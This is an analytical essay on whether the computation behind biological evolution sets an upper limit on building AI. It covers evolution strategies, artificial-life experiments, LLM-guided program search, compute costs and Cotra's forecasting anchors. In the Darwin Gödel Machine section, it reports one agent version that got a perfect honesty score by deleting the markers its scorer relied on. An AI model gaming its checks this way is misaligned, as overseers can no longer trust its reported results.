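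The number of copies needed can therefore grow with the number of weights. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the variance of the estimate for a table of weights with m rows and n columns is proportional to mn + 1, and averaging over N copies divides it by N. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it takes about a million copies just to make the noise as small as the signal. Backpropagation on the same examples takes about as much computation as three runs of the network.

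Backpropagation works only when small changes in the weights change the score smoothly, and many goals don't meet this condition. For example, a long answer to a mathematics problem may only be marked right or wrong. In such cases, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards, must estimate the gradient from sampled answers, and its estimates are noisy too. Evolution strategies are most competitive on problems of this kind.

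Natural selection has no equivalent of backpropagation, but it did have a compact search space. Cotra puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes, while the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Evolution searched for short recipes that grow large brains, and development and learning mostly set the individual synapses. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a recipe, so an engineer who evolves the weights of a large network directly may give up one of natural selection's advantages.

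### From 30 copies to a million

In 2017, OpenAI researchers led by Tim Salimans revived interest in evolution strategies by showing that they could roughly match reinforcement learning on video games and simulated movement, though they needed more data. The networks had at most a few million weights. Later papers disagree on how many copies of the network the researchers used. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440.

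Qiu and colleagues then applied the method to all the weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each round used only 30 altered copies of the model. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across the seven models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods given the same number of training evaluations. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 percent to 14.4 percent, while reinforcement learning got it no higher than 0.5 percent.

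Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) only partly reproduced these results in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, which reran the comparison with two of the models and a different implementation of GRPO.

| Model | Test by | GRPO accuracy on Countdown | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
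| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

GRPO did far better in the second test, which suggests that much of the original gap came from a weak baseline. Abdi and colleagues also compared the methods on three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored slightly higher in five of the six comparisons. They describe the two methods as within three or four points of each other, but that excludes the Llama result on Countdown, where the gap was 22 points.

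Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged older skills. As training on Countdown continued, the Qwen model's accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10 percent from its best level, but it stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that such large changes need not cause forgetting. It found that other skills largely survive under suitable training settings, and it attributes the earlier result to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 examples from each set.

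Thirty copies were enough to improve networks with billions of weights, although the formula for noise suggests that billions of copies might be necessary. This is probably because only a few directions of change matter in a model that has already learned a great deal. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that few dimensions are important in this kind of further training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also found that larger pretrained models need fewer copies. The search was efficient because earlier training with backpropagation on human text had already brought the model close to a good solution.

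A search from scratch needs far more copies. Sarkar and colleagues developed a method called EGGROLL that makes very large populations practical. An ordinary evolution strategy needs a separate random number for every weight in each copy, so a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights needs a million. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and each column, 2,000 in all, and multiplies each row's number by each column's to get the million alterations. The individual alterations are less varied, but averaging over many copies restores most of the lost variety. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, the simplification adds only about 0.4 percent to the variance for a table of this size. In models with a billion weights, EGGROLL made training with large populations about a hundred times faster.

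Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from random weights, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model's error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained with backpropagation. The two models had different designs, and the second was trained with a basic version of backpropagation, so the scores are not directly comparable. Both scores are poor, since good language models get below one bit per byte. The experiment shows that an evolutionary method can begin to learn language without backpropagation, but it relied on a population of a million, a smooth measure of success and a supply of human text.

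### Why artificial life stops producing new things

All these methods improve a network at a task someone has specified. Natural selection had no specified task, and some researchers have tried to reproduce that too. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. The programs that copy themselves fastest become common without anyone scoring them.

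Ray started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions. Mutation soon produced parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost their own copying code and used their neighbors' instead. Programs that resisted the parasites appeared next, followed by others that exploited the parasites. After that, the runs mostly produced variations on the same strategies and shorter programs that copied themselves faster, and no lineage kept getting more complex.

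A related system called Avida, first developed in 1993, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which finds the positions where two binary numbers match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of 50. Selection could build the complex ability out of simpler ones only because the researchers had rewarded the simpler ones too. Once a population could perform all nine operations, there were no further abilities for the system to reward.

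Researchers call the missing property *open-ended evolution* but don't agree on what it requires. One plausible explanation is that these worlds offer too few ways to survive and reproduce. In Tierra, programs succeed mainly by getting shorter so that they copy faster, and a program can only get so short before it stops working. In nature, each new kind of organism becomes food, shelter or a threat for others, which creates new problems for selection to solve. Once there are trees, for example, animals can benefit from climbing. Another possibility is that the programs' instruction sets are so simple that few series of small improvements lead to anything more complex.

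These experiments were tiny. A computer of the early 1990s running at 10^7 operations per second would have performed about 3 × 10^14 in a year, about 26 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. The experiments' failure therefore doesn't prove that a larger search would fail. But the programs in Tierra stopped changing in interesting ways long before they ran out of computer time, and a faster machine running the same simulated world would mostly reach the same plateau sooner. More computation helps only if new traits keep becoming advantageous in the simulated world, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

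### Learning from human text

AI developers avoided having to build such a world by training models on a record of the real one. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in text that people have written. The text contains facts, arguments, plans and descriptions of human behavior. Its writers had brains shaped by evolution and drew on knowledge that many earlier generations had collected.

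Culture accumulates knowledge much faster than genes do. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* roughly estimates the difference. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while the genome gets one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes into lasting culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. This assumes that a brain update carries about as much information as a generation of selection, and the share that passes into culture is a guess. Still, it is hard to doubt that culture is faster, because people went from stone tools to computers with little genetic change.

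*why is neuron count of human brain relevant to ai timelines* goes further and argues that most of the information behind a human mind is learned, with evolution contributing less than 100 megabytes. A library holds far more than that, but the text shortcut may be less powerful than this comparison suggests. The size of a design is a poor measure of how hard it is to find, as the example of the one working design in 10^20 shows, and evolution's share may include the rules that let a brain learn so much from so little experience.

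Language models need much more experience than people. Cotra calculated that OpenAI's GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, about as many as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. This may be partly because the model starts with random weights and has to learn things a baby may be born with, such as a sense of how objects, faces and language work. Even so, 100 lifetimes is negligible compared with the 10^28 or more lifetimes in evolution. Text also gives much richer feedback than survival does. Training compares the model's prediction with the actual text at every token and uses backpropagation to adjust all the weights, while an animal's whole life contributes at most a bit or two of information to selection.

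People disagree about whether this counts as skipping evolution's search. One view is that it does, because the text already exists and developers don't have to spend computation evolving the brains that wrote it. Shulman and Bostrom made the same kind of allowance when they left out molecular evolution. If the question is how much computation a developer needs today, the savings from text belong in G.

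The opposing view is that the developer is copying from beings that are already intelligent. A language model's abilities show that a network can learn from what those beings have written, but they are no evidence that blind search would find intelligence at an affordable cost. A model trained by imitation might also reproduce people's conclusions without being able to reach new ones. Experiments have answered this second concern, at least for some tasks. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Developers of language models also follow training on text with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so the models can learn solutions that nobody wrote down.

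The first part of the objection is correct if the question is how likely intelligence is to evolve on other planets, since that estimate should ignore what language models learn from text. But an upper limit on the difficulty of building AI should count it, because developers have the text. However, a large G obtained in this way makes the evolutionary argument less important. If human text makes the search practical, then the evidence that AI is feasible comes mostly from the success of language models and has little to do with the amount of computation evolution used.

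### Letting a model propose the changes

A trained model can also make an evolutionary search more efficient. Random mutation usually breaks a computer program, so most trials are wasted. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest sensible changes, and ordinary selection can then keep the ones that work. Qiu and colleagues list this use of language models as a popular research direction in evolutionary algorithms.

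Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works in four steps:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it.
2. The system picks promising earlier programs from a database and shows them to a language model along with their scores.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database if it is good enough.

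AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on an algorithm from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used a weaker language model and needed millions of proposals for a typical problem, whereas AlphaEvolve needed thousands. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later in 2025, found a new best solution for packing circles into a square after about 150 proposals. These results show that a better source of changes can reduce the number of trials by orders of magnitude, but they don't measure a trend precisely because the problems differ.

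Each trial also takes more computation, because a language model has to write the proposal. Random mutation takes almost none, while a large model may use 10^14 FLOP or more to write a page of code. The extra computation is worthwhile if blind mutation would need vastly more trials, as it would for most useful programs. But the model's knowledge of code came from human text, so a developer who starts with nothing can't use this shortcut.

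The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented in 2025, applies the method to an AI agent's own code. The agent is a language model together with the program that gives it tools and instructions. It proposes changes to that program, and the system tests each new version on coding problems. To avoid getting stuck in local optima, the system keeps some versions that are not the best so far, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a better one later. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on a test of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the search improved how the agent used the model's intelligence but not the training that produced it.

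Searches of this kind work best where a program can score the candidates quickly and reliably, as in mathematics and coding. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted the agent to stop claiming that it had run tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims. The researchers caught this because they could read the code and knew what an honest solution looks like. A fitness function for general intelligence would have to be hard to trick across a much wider range of tasks, including ones where nobody knows the right answer.

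## How fast affordable computation is growing, and what limits it

However much of evolution's work engineers skip, they have to pay for the rest. B, the computation that a developer can buy, is the product of four quantities:

B = H × p × u × t

where

- H is the value in dollars of the hardware the developer uses;
- p is the peak speed that a dollar of hardware provides, in FLOP/s;
- u is the share of the peak speed that the program achieves, often about a third in large training runs;
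- t is the length of the run in seconds.

Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power. It performs up to about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so each dollar paid for about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A developer who used $1 billion worth of this hardware for 90 days, at a third of its peak speed, would get about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

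Better software could raise u by a factor of three at most. Any larger gain has to come from spending, price or time.

### Spending, price and running time

The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), except the rate for the length of training runs, which Epoch AI estimated separately from 38 language models.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest language-model training runs | 5× | since 2020 |
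| Cost of a training run | 3.5× | recent years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Length of a training run | 1.4× | since 2020 |

The cost of a run already reflects its length, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Growth in computation should therefore be close to growth in cost multiplied by growth in performance per dollar, and it is close to that product, 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 suggests that the value of the hardware in use has risen about 2.5-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a somewhat lower estimate of 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical computation, which combines data from 2020 to 2025 with projections of what AI companies plan to do.

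Spending on computation has grown fastest. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals also cover research and serving customers, so only part of the money goes to any single training run.

Performance per dollar has improved much more slowly, and in spurts. Epoch AI found that it rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth averaged 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. This average is based on purchase prices, and developers who rent chips may see a different trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that strong demand in early 2026 raised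 the hourly rental price of AI chips by about 30 percent.

The trend toward longer runs will probably end soon. A run uses the hardware and methods available when it begins, so a competitor who starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and training methods by a factor of 3, or 4.05 together. If a developer starts d years before a deadline, the result is proportional to

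d × 4.05^(−d)

This is largest when d is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months). Runs will reach that length around May 2027 if they keep getting longer at the current rate, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

An evolutionary search might justify a longer run. If its method never improved, the only reason to delay starting would be to get better hardware. With hardware improving 1.49-fold a year, the best run length would be 1 ÷ ln 1.49, or about two and a half years. That is 3.5 times as long as 8.6 months, so it would add only about half an order of magnitude of computation.

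### The largest training runs

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training computation of any known model. Our World in Data puts it at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is about 100 trillion times as large. Cotra assumed a rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all the nematodes on Earth, and at that rate evolution would use as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training in about a minute and a half.

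The record has recently grown more slowly than the trend. xAI released the previous record holder, Grok 4, in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold yearly growth would have raised the record more than sixfold by September 2026, but it less than doubled. Two months after Grok 4's release, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) opened a forecasting question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, on whether anyone will pass 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. GPT-6 Astra is 6 percent short of that threshold.

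Missing data may explain much of the slowdown. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no computation estimate, and that many of those are the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic isn't among them despite spending close to $40 billion a year on computation, which suggests that some very large runs are missing.

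The existing estimates are also uncertain, because few developers report how much computation they used. Researchers often infer it from the hardware, the length of the run or even the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes three levels of confidence, with estimates accurate to within factors of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction. Even the widest margin is only 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would leave most of the gap to the evolution anchor.

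### What the 2012 comparison missed

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom expected computing power to grow tenfold every 6.7 years from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s, a rate too slow to match evolution's computation within a century. They thought that more hardware, specialized hardware or longer runs could add only a few more orders of magnitude.

The largest known AI data center in late 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at peak. At the 2012 pace, a machine of that speed would not have existed until about 2047.

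A faster Moore's law explains little of the increase in speed from the K computer to Colossus 2. The 2012 rate was a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, or a factor of 1.41 a year. The recent rate is 1.49 a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years, and the 2012 rate is well within its uncertainty. Over 14 years, the 2012 rate would have multiplied the K computer's speed by about 120, to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Colossus 2 is more than a thousand times faster than that.

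Specialized chips account for part of the difference. Supercomputers like the K computer mainly do arithmetic on high-precision 64-bit numbers. Neural networks can learn with much less precision, and AI chips have circuits called tensor cores that quickly multiply large tables of low-precision numbers. An H100 is about 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones. Rahman writes in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that specialization and new number formats contributed to performance growth, along with rising transistor counts.

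Larger budgets account for most of the rest. The K computer cost more than $1 billion, while Colossus 2 would cost about $75 billion at the New Carlisle price of $50,000 per H100, or up to 75 times as much. Multiplying this by the factor of 15 gives about 1,100, roughly enough to explain the difference. The cost of Colossus 2 is only a guess, though, because it is based on another site.

The computation used in training runs grew even faster than the machines did, because early researchers used very little of what was available. One language model from 2010 took 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. The K computer could have done that in about five seconds. Training GPT-6 Astra took 17 billion times as much computation, which would have taken the K computer 3,000 years.

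The computation used to train AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending. Much of the increase in spending came from a one-time move from ordinary computers to some of the most expensive machines ever built. Further increases require ever larger machines, which are harder to fund.

### What 10^41 FLOP would cost

The prices and energy totals below are new, rough calculations rather than published estimates. They leave out bodies, environments and bad luck.

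The cheapest case includes only the cost of the chips. In late 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. This figure is the chips' speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers they work on, so for 16-bit arithmetic the speed is about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A chip that ran at its peak speed for four years would perform 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar. At that price, 10^41 FLOP would cost about $9 × 10^21, or 76 million years of the world's current economic output of about $1.2 × 10^14 a year.

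A more realistic case uses the New Carlisle price for a complete data center and assumes that programs run at a third of peak speed. A dollar then buys 8 × 10^17 FLOP over four years. As a check, training GPT-6 Astra would cost $1.1 billion at this price, which is plausible for one of the largest training runs. The evolution anchor would cost about $10^23, or roughly a billion years of world output.

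Renting existing chips would not help much. By the end of 2025, the world had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would be equivalent to 66 million H100s by the end of 2026. Running together at full speed, those chips would need about 50 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

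Energy is a separate obstacle. An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. At that efficiency, the evolution anchor would take 7 × 10^28 joules. Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips reach about 10^13 FLOP per joule, but only with four-bit numbers, which can take just 16 values and may be too coarse for simulating neurons. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, allows far better efficiency in principle.

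| Hardware | Energy for 10^41 FLOP (joules) | Years of world energy use | Equivalent in sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 7 × 10^28 | 120 million | 13,000 years |
| Rubin, four-bit numbers | 10^28 | 17 million | 1,800 years |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins, 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^23 | 480 | 19 days |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins, 100 bit erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^22 | 48 | 2 days |

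The comparisons assume that each year people use about 6 × 10^20 joules and Earth receives about 5.5 × 10^24 joules of sunlight, including what it reflects. Even a perfect computer would need at least as much energy as the world uses in 48 years. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost as much as the world's economic output over three to 33 years.

The heat would be a problem too. It would average 2 to 18 watts per square meter if spread over one year and the planet's whole surface, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts per square meter.

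Energy is now a small part of the price of computation. Buying 10^28 joules of electricity would cost about $1.4 × 10^20, far less than the chips. But if efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year from Rubin's level, it will reach the Landauer limit in 31 to 38 years, depending on how many bits a FLOP erases. Real hardware will almost certainly stop improving well before then. Only a computer that avoided erasing information could pass the limit, and nobody has built a practical one.

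This strengthens an old objection to Cotra's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law continues indefinitely. If it does, computation eventually becomes cheap enough for any method, even simulating 500 million years of evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that this is one background assumption among many, and that AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down. That is a good reply for methods that need a few more orders of magnitude of computation, but not for a search that would still cost years of world output when computers reach the limit.

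### Money, chips and power

If computation kept growing fivefold a year, it would close a gap of 14 orders of magnitude in about 20 years. But the cost of a run, starting from $1.1 billion, would also keep growing 3.5-fold a year. A single run would cost 1 percent of today's annual world output in under six years, all of it in about nine, and more than 700,000 times as much after 20. Current growth therefore can't last long enough to reach the evolution anchor, regardless of progress in chips.

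Total investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of US output, according to Epoch AI. This investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion of capital in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

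Leading developers can increase their computation faster than the rest of the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. In a scenario Epoch AI considers, their computation grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. A 20 percent share would then double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five.

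After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Even with chips improving, sustaining fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would exceed today's world output in 2034. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Otherwise growth in computation will have to slow, but it won't stop, because even constant investment adds chips every year, and the new chips will be better than the old ones.

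Chip production also limits how fast computation can grow. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the main bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit. The factories that print the processors were not the main constraint. Memory and packaging plants can expand, so these bottlenecks slow the growth of supply but set no obvious permanent ceiling.

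Power plants and data centers also take time to build. Epoch AI finds that a data center using a gigawatt, about as much power as a million US homes, takes about two years to complete, and expects current trends to continue through 2030. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts using a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. More and more data centers are securing their own power plants instead of relying only on utilities. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies plan to build just for data centers. Plans often fall through, but the total is a useful measure of the industry's ambitions. Running all of it for a year would produce 5.6 × 10^18 joules of electricity, almost 1 percent of the world's annual energy use. Another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants are under construction on the grid to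 meet growing demand, much of it from data centers.

These figures make it possible to estimate how large a search developers could eventually afford. The first row of the table is the current record, and the others are rough calculations:

- The 2027 figure starts from the forecast by Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to complete over 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.
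- The 2030 figure assumes that the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year.
- The figures for 2040 and 2060 assume a budget of $1.2 trillion, or 1 percent of today's world output, for a single search. They also assume that performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year.
- The last row assumes perfectly efficient computers that use all the electricity from the planned 177 gigawatts of gas plants for a year.

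| Case | Largest search (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 14 |
| Nine months at Fairwater, from the end of 2027 | 4 × 10^28 | 12 |
| Current growth to 2030 | 6 × 10^29 | 11 |
| $1.2 trillion in 2040 | 3 × 10^32 | 8.5 |
| $1.2 trillion in 2060 | 8 × 10^35 | 5 |
| 177 gigawatts for a year at the Landauer limit | 2 × 10^36 to 2 × 10^37 | 4 to 5 |

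The estimate for 2030 is fairly plausible, because a run of that size would cost about $150 billion, a large but conceivable share of the more than $1 trillion the industry invests each year. The later estimates require much more optimism, because few technologies improve at a steady rate for 34 years and no company has ever spent $1.2 trillion on one project. A reasonable upper limit is about 10^30 FLOP by 2030 and 10^37 FLOP in the long run, unless people produce far more energy than they do now.

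Engineers would therefore have to make the search at least 10^11 times as efficient as natural selection to afford it in 2030, or at least 10^4 times as efficient if computers reached their physical limits. Both figures are within the range that Shulman and Bostrom considered possible. Bad luck in evolution, or an environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate, would raise both figures.

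Much faster economic growth would change these limits. With a hundred times as much energy, perfectly efficient computers could perform 10^41 FLOP in about six months to five years. But the most likely cause of such growth is AI that can do most human work, and developers who already had such AI would not need to repeat evolution's search to get it.

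## From computation to dates: the forecasts and how they fared

Turning an amount of computation into a date takes a starting point, a target and a growth rate. Computation grows by multiplication, so the arithmetic is easiest in orders of magnitude:

years until affordable = orders of magnitude between the largest run today and the target ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 10^27 FLOP to train, which is 14 orders of magnitude below the 10^41 FLOP needed for the search. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 0.56 of an order of magnitude each year, and a developer could run the search in 14 ÷ 0.56 = 25 years.

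Developers also learn to do more with the same computation. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and *effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the gains from that progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms have improved about threefold a year. Physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold.

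The table also includes a target of 10^36 FLOP. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the evolution anchor's requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of five orders of magnitude.

| Target (FLOP) | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 3.6× (physical) | 25 | 2052 |
| 10^41 | 10.7× (effective) | 14 | 2040 |
| 10^36 | 3.6× (physical) | 16 | 2043 |
| 10^36 | 10.7× (effective) | 9 | 2035 |

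These dates don't account for bodies, environments or bad luck. They also assume that growth never slows, but limits on money and power will slow it well before 2052.

The 2035 date may also count the same efficiency gains twice. The calculation starts with a search 100,000 times as efficient as evolution's, then adds nine years of threefold annual improvements, which multiply to about 20,000. This is valid only if engineers can already achieve the first gain. If the reduction to 10^36 depends on future algorithmic progress, the forecast should use only the growth rate of physical computation. The date is then 2043 at the earliest, and later if the algorithms aren't ready by then.

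Another problem is that the threefold rate comes mainly from neural networks trained with backpropagation. A better way to filter training text, for example, doesn't help a search that has to simulate worms in soil. In the comments on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Sempere's post about simulating environments, one person suggested that the evolution anchor might fall more slowly than estimates based on neural networks. Another replied that it could also fall faster, and that the rate hardly matters because nobody will ever get near the evolution anchor. Dismissing the rate is reasonable for someone who expects AI to arrive by a route that needs less computation, but the rate matters a great deal to the claim that the search itself will become feasible. Nobody has measured the rate for such a search, so physical growth is the safer choice.

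Even that may be too generous. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* warns that developers could afford the search before they know which set of designs to search.

### How an upper limit becomes a yearly chance

An upper limit can affect a forecast long before anyone reaches it. Suppose a forecaster is sure that 10^41 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI, knows that 10^27 has not been, and has no idea where between them the requirement lies. The simplest approach is to spread belief evenly over the 14 orders of magnitude, so that each gets 1/14, or about 7 percent. The chance of success in the coming year is then

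orders of magnitude gained this year ÷ orders of magnitude remaining

The table compares three growth rates. The slowest, 1.49-fold a year, is the recent rate of improvement in AI chip performance per dollar. Computation would grow only this fast if budgets stopped rising. The last column uses a limit of 10^61 FLOP, which would apply if evolution on Earth depended on one extremely unlikely step.

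| Yearly growth | Orders gained | Chance per year, limit 10^41 | Chance per year, limit 10^61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7× (effective) | 1.03 | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 3.6× (physical) | 0.56 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.49× (chip prices only) | 0.17 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Now suppose computation grows 3.6-fold a year for ten years and 1.49-fold a year after that. The first decade covers 5.6 of the 14 orders of magnitude, so it gets 40 percent of the probability. The second covers 1.7 and gets 12 percent. The chance that AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, drops from about 6 percent in the last fast year to 2 percent in the first slow one.

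Carl Shulman used this reasoning in the debate over Cotra's forecast. He argued that rapid growth in AI investment was closing much of the gap between existing training runs and an amount of computation that should be more than enough. He concluded that forecasters should concentrate probability in the years of rapid growth and expect a lower chance per year afterward if hardware stops improving. Shulman also thought that people's advantages over evolution justified assigning less probability to the top of the range.

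An even spread is only a starting point, because it ignores what AI systems can already do. In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10^23 FLOP, 18 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Developers have since covered four of those orders without producing transformative AI, which by the rule above raises the probability of each remaining order from 5.6 to 7.1 percent. But the models also became far more capable, which is a reason to put extra probability on the next few orders of magnitude. The upper limit can't be used to work out how much.

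### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast replaced the even spread with six estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using the algorithms of that year. Each estimate starts from a biological quantity, which she called an anchor. Four of them use the same formula:

training computation = F × H × D

where

- F is the computation the model performs per second of its experience, about 10^16 FLOP, or ten times her estimate for a human brain;
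- H is the *effective horizon*, the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well;
- D is the number of such stretches of experience in the training, which increases with the number of adjustable weights in the model.

If H is nine hours, or about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, and D is 10^14, training takes about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Predicting the next word has a very short horizon because the answer comes immediately. Learning to run a research project might have a horizon of months. Cotra considered the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and changing it from about half a minute to a year raises the estimate by seven orders of magnitude.

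| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's learning from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain, with a typical horizon of half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
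| Medium horizon | A network somewhat larger than a brain, with a typical horizon of nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network with a typical horizon of a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than the evolution anchor predicts | none | 10% |

Cotra also adjusted her forecast for the amounts of computation that developers had already tried. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would have built transformative AI or made a lot of money from something close to it. She ruled out all amounts below that level and reduced the probability of amounts from there up to 10^27. The adjustment removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and hardly affected the higher anchors.

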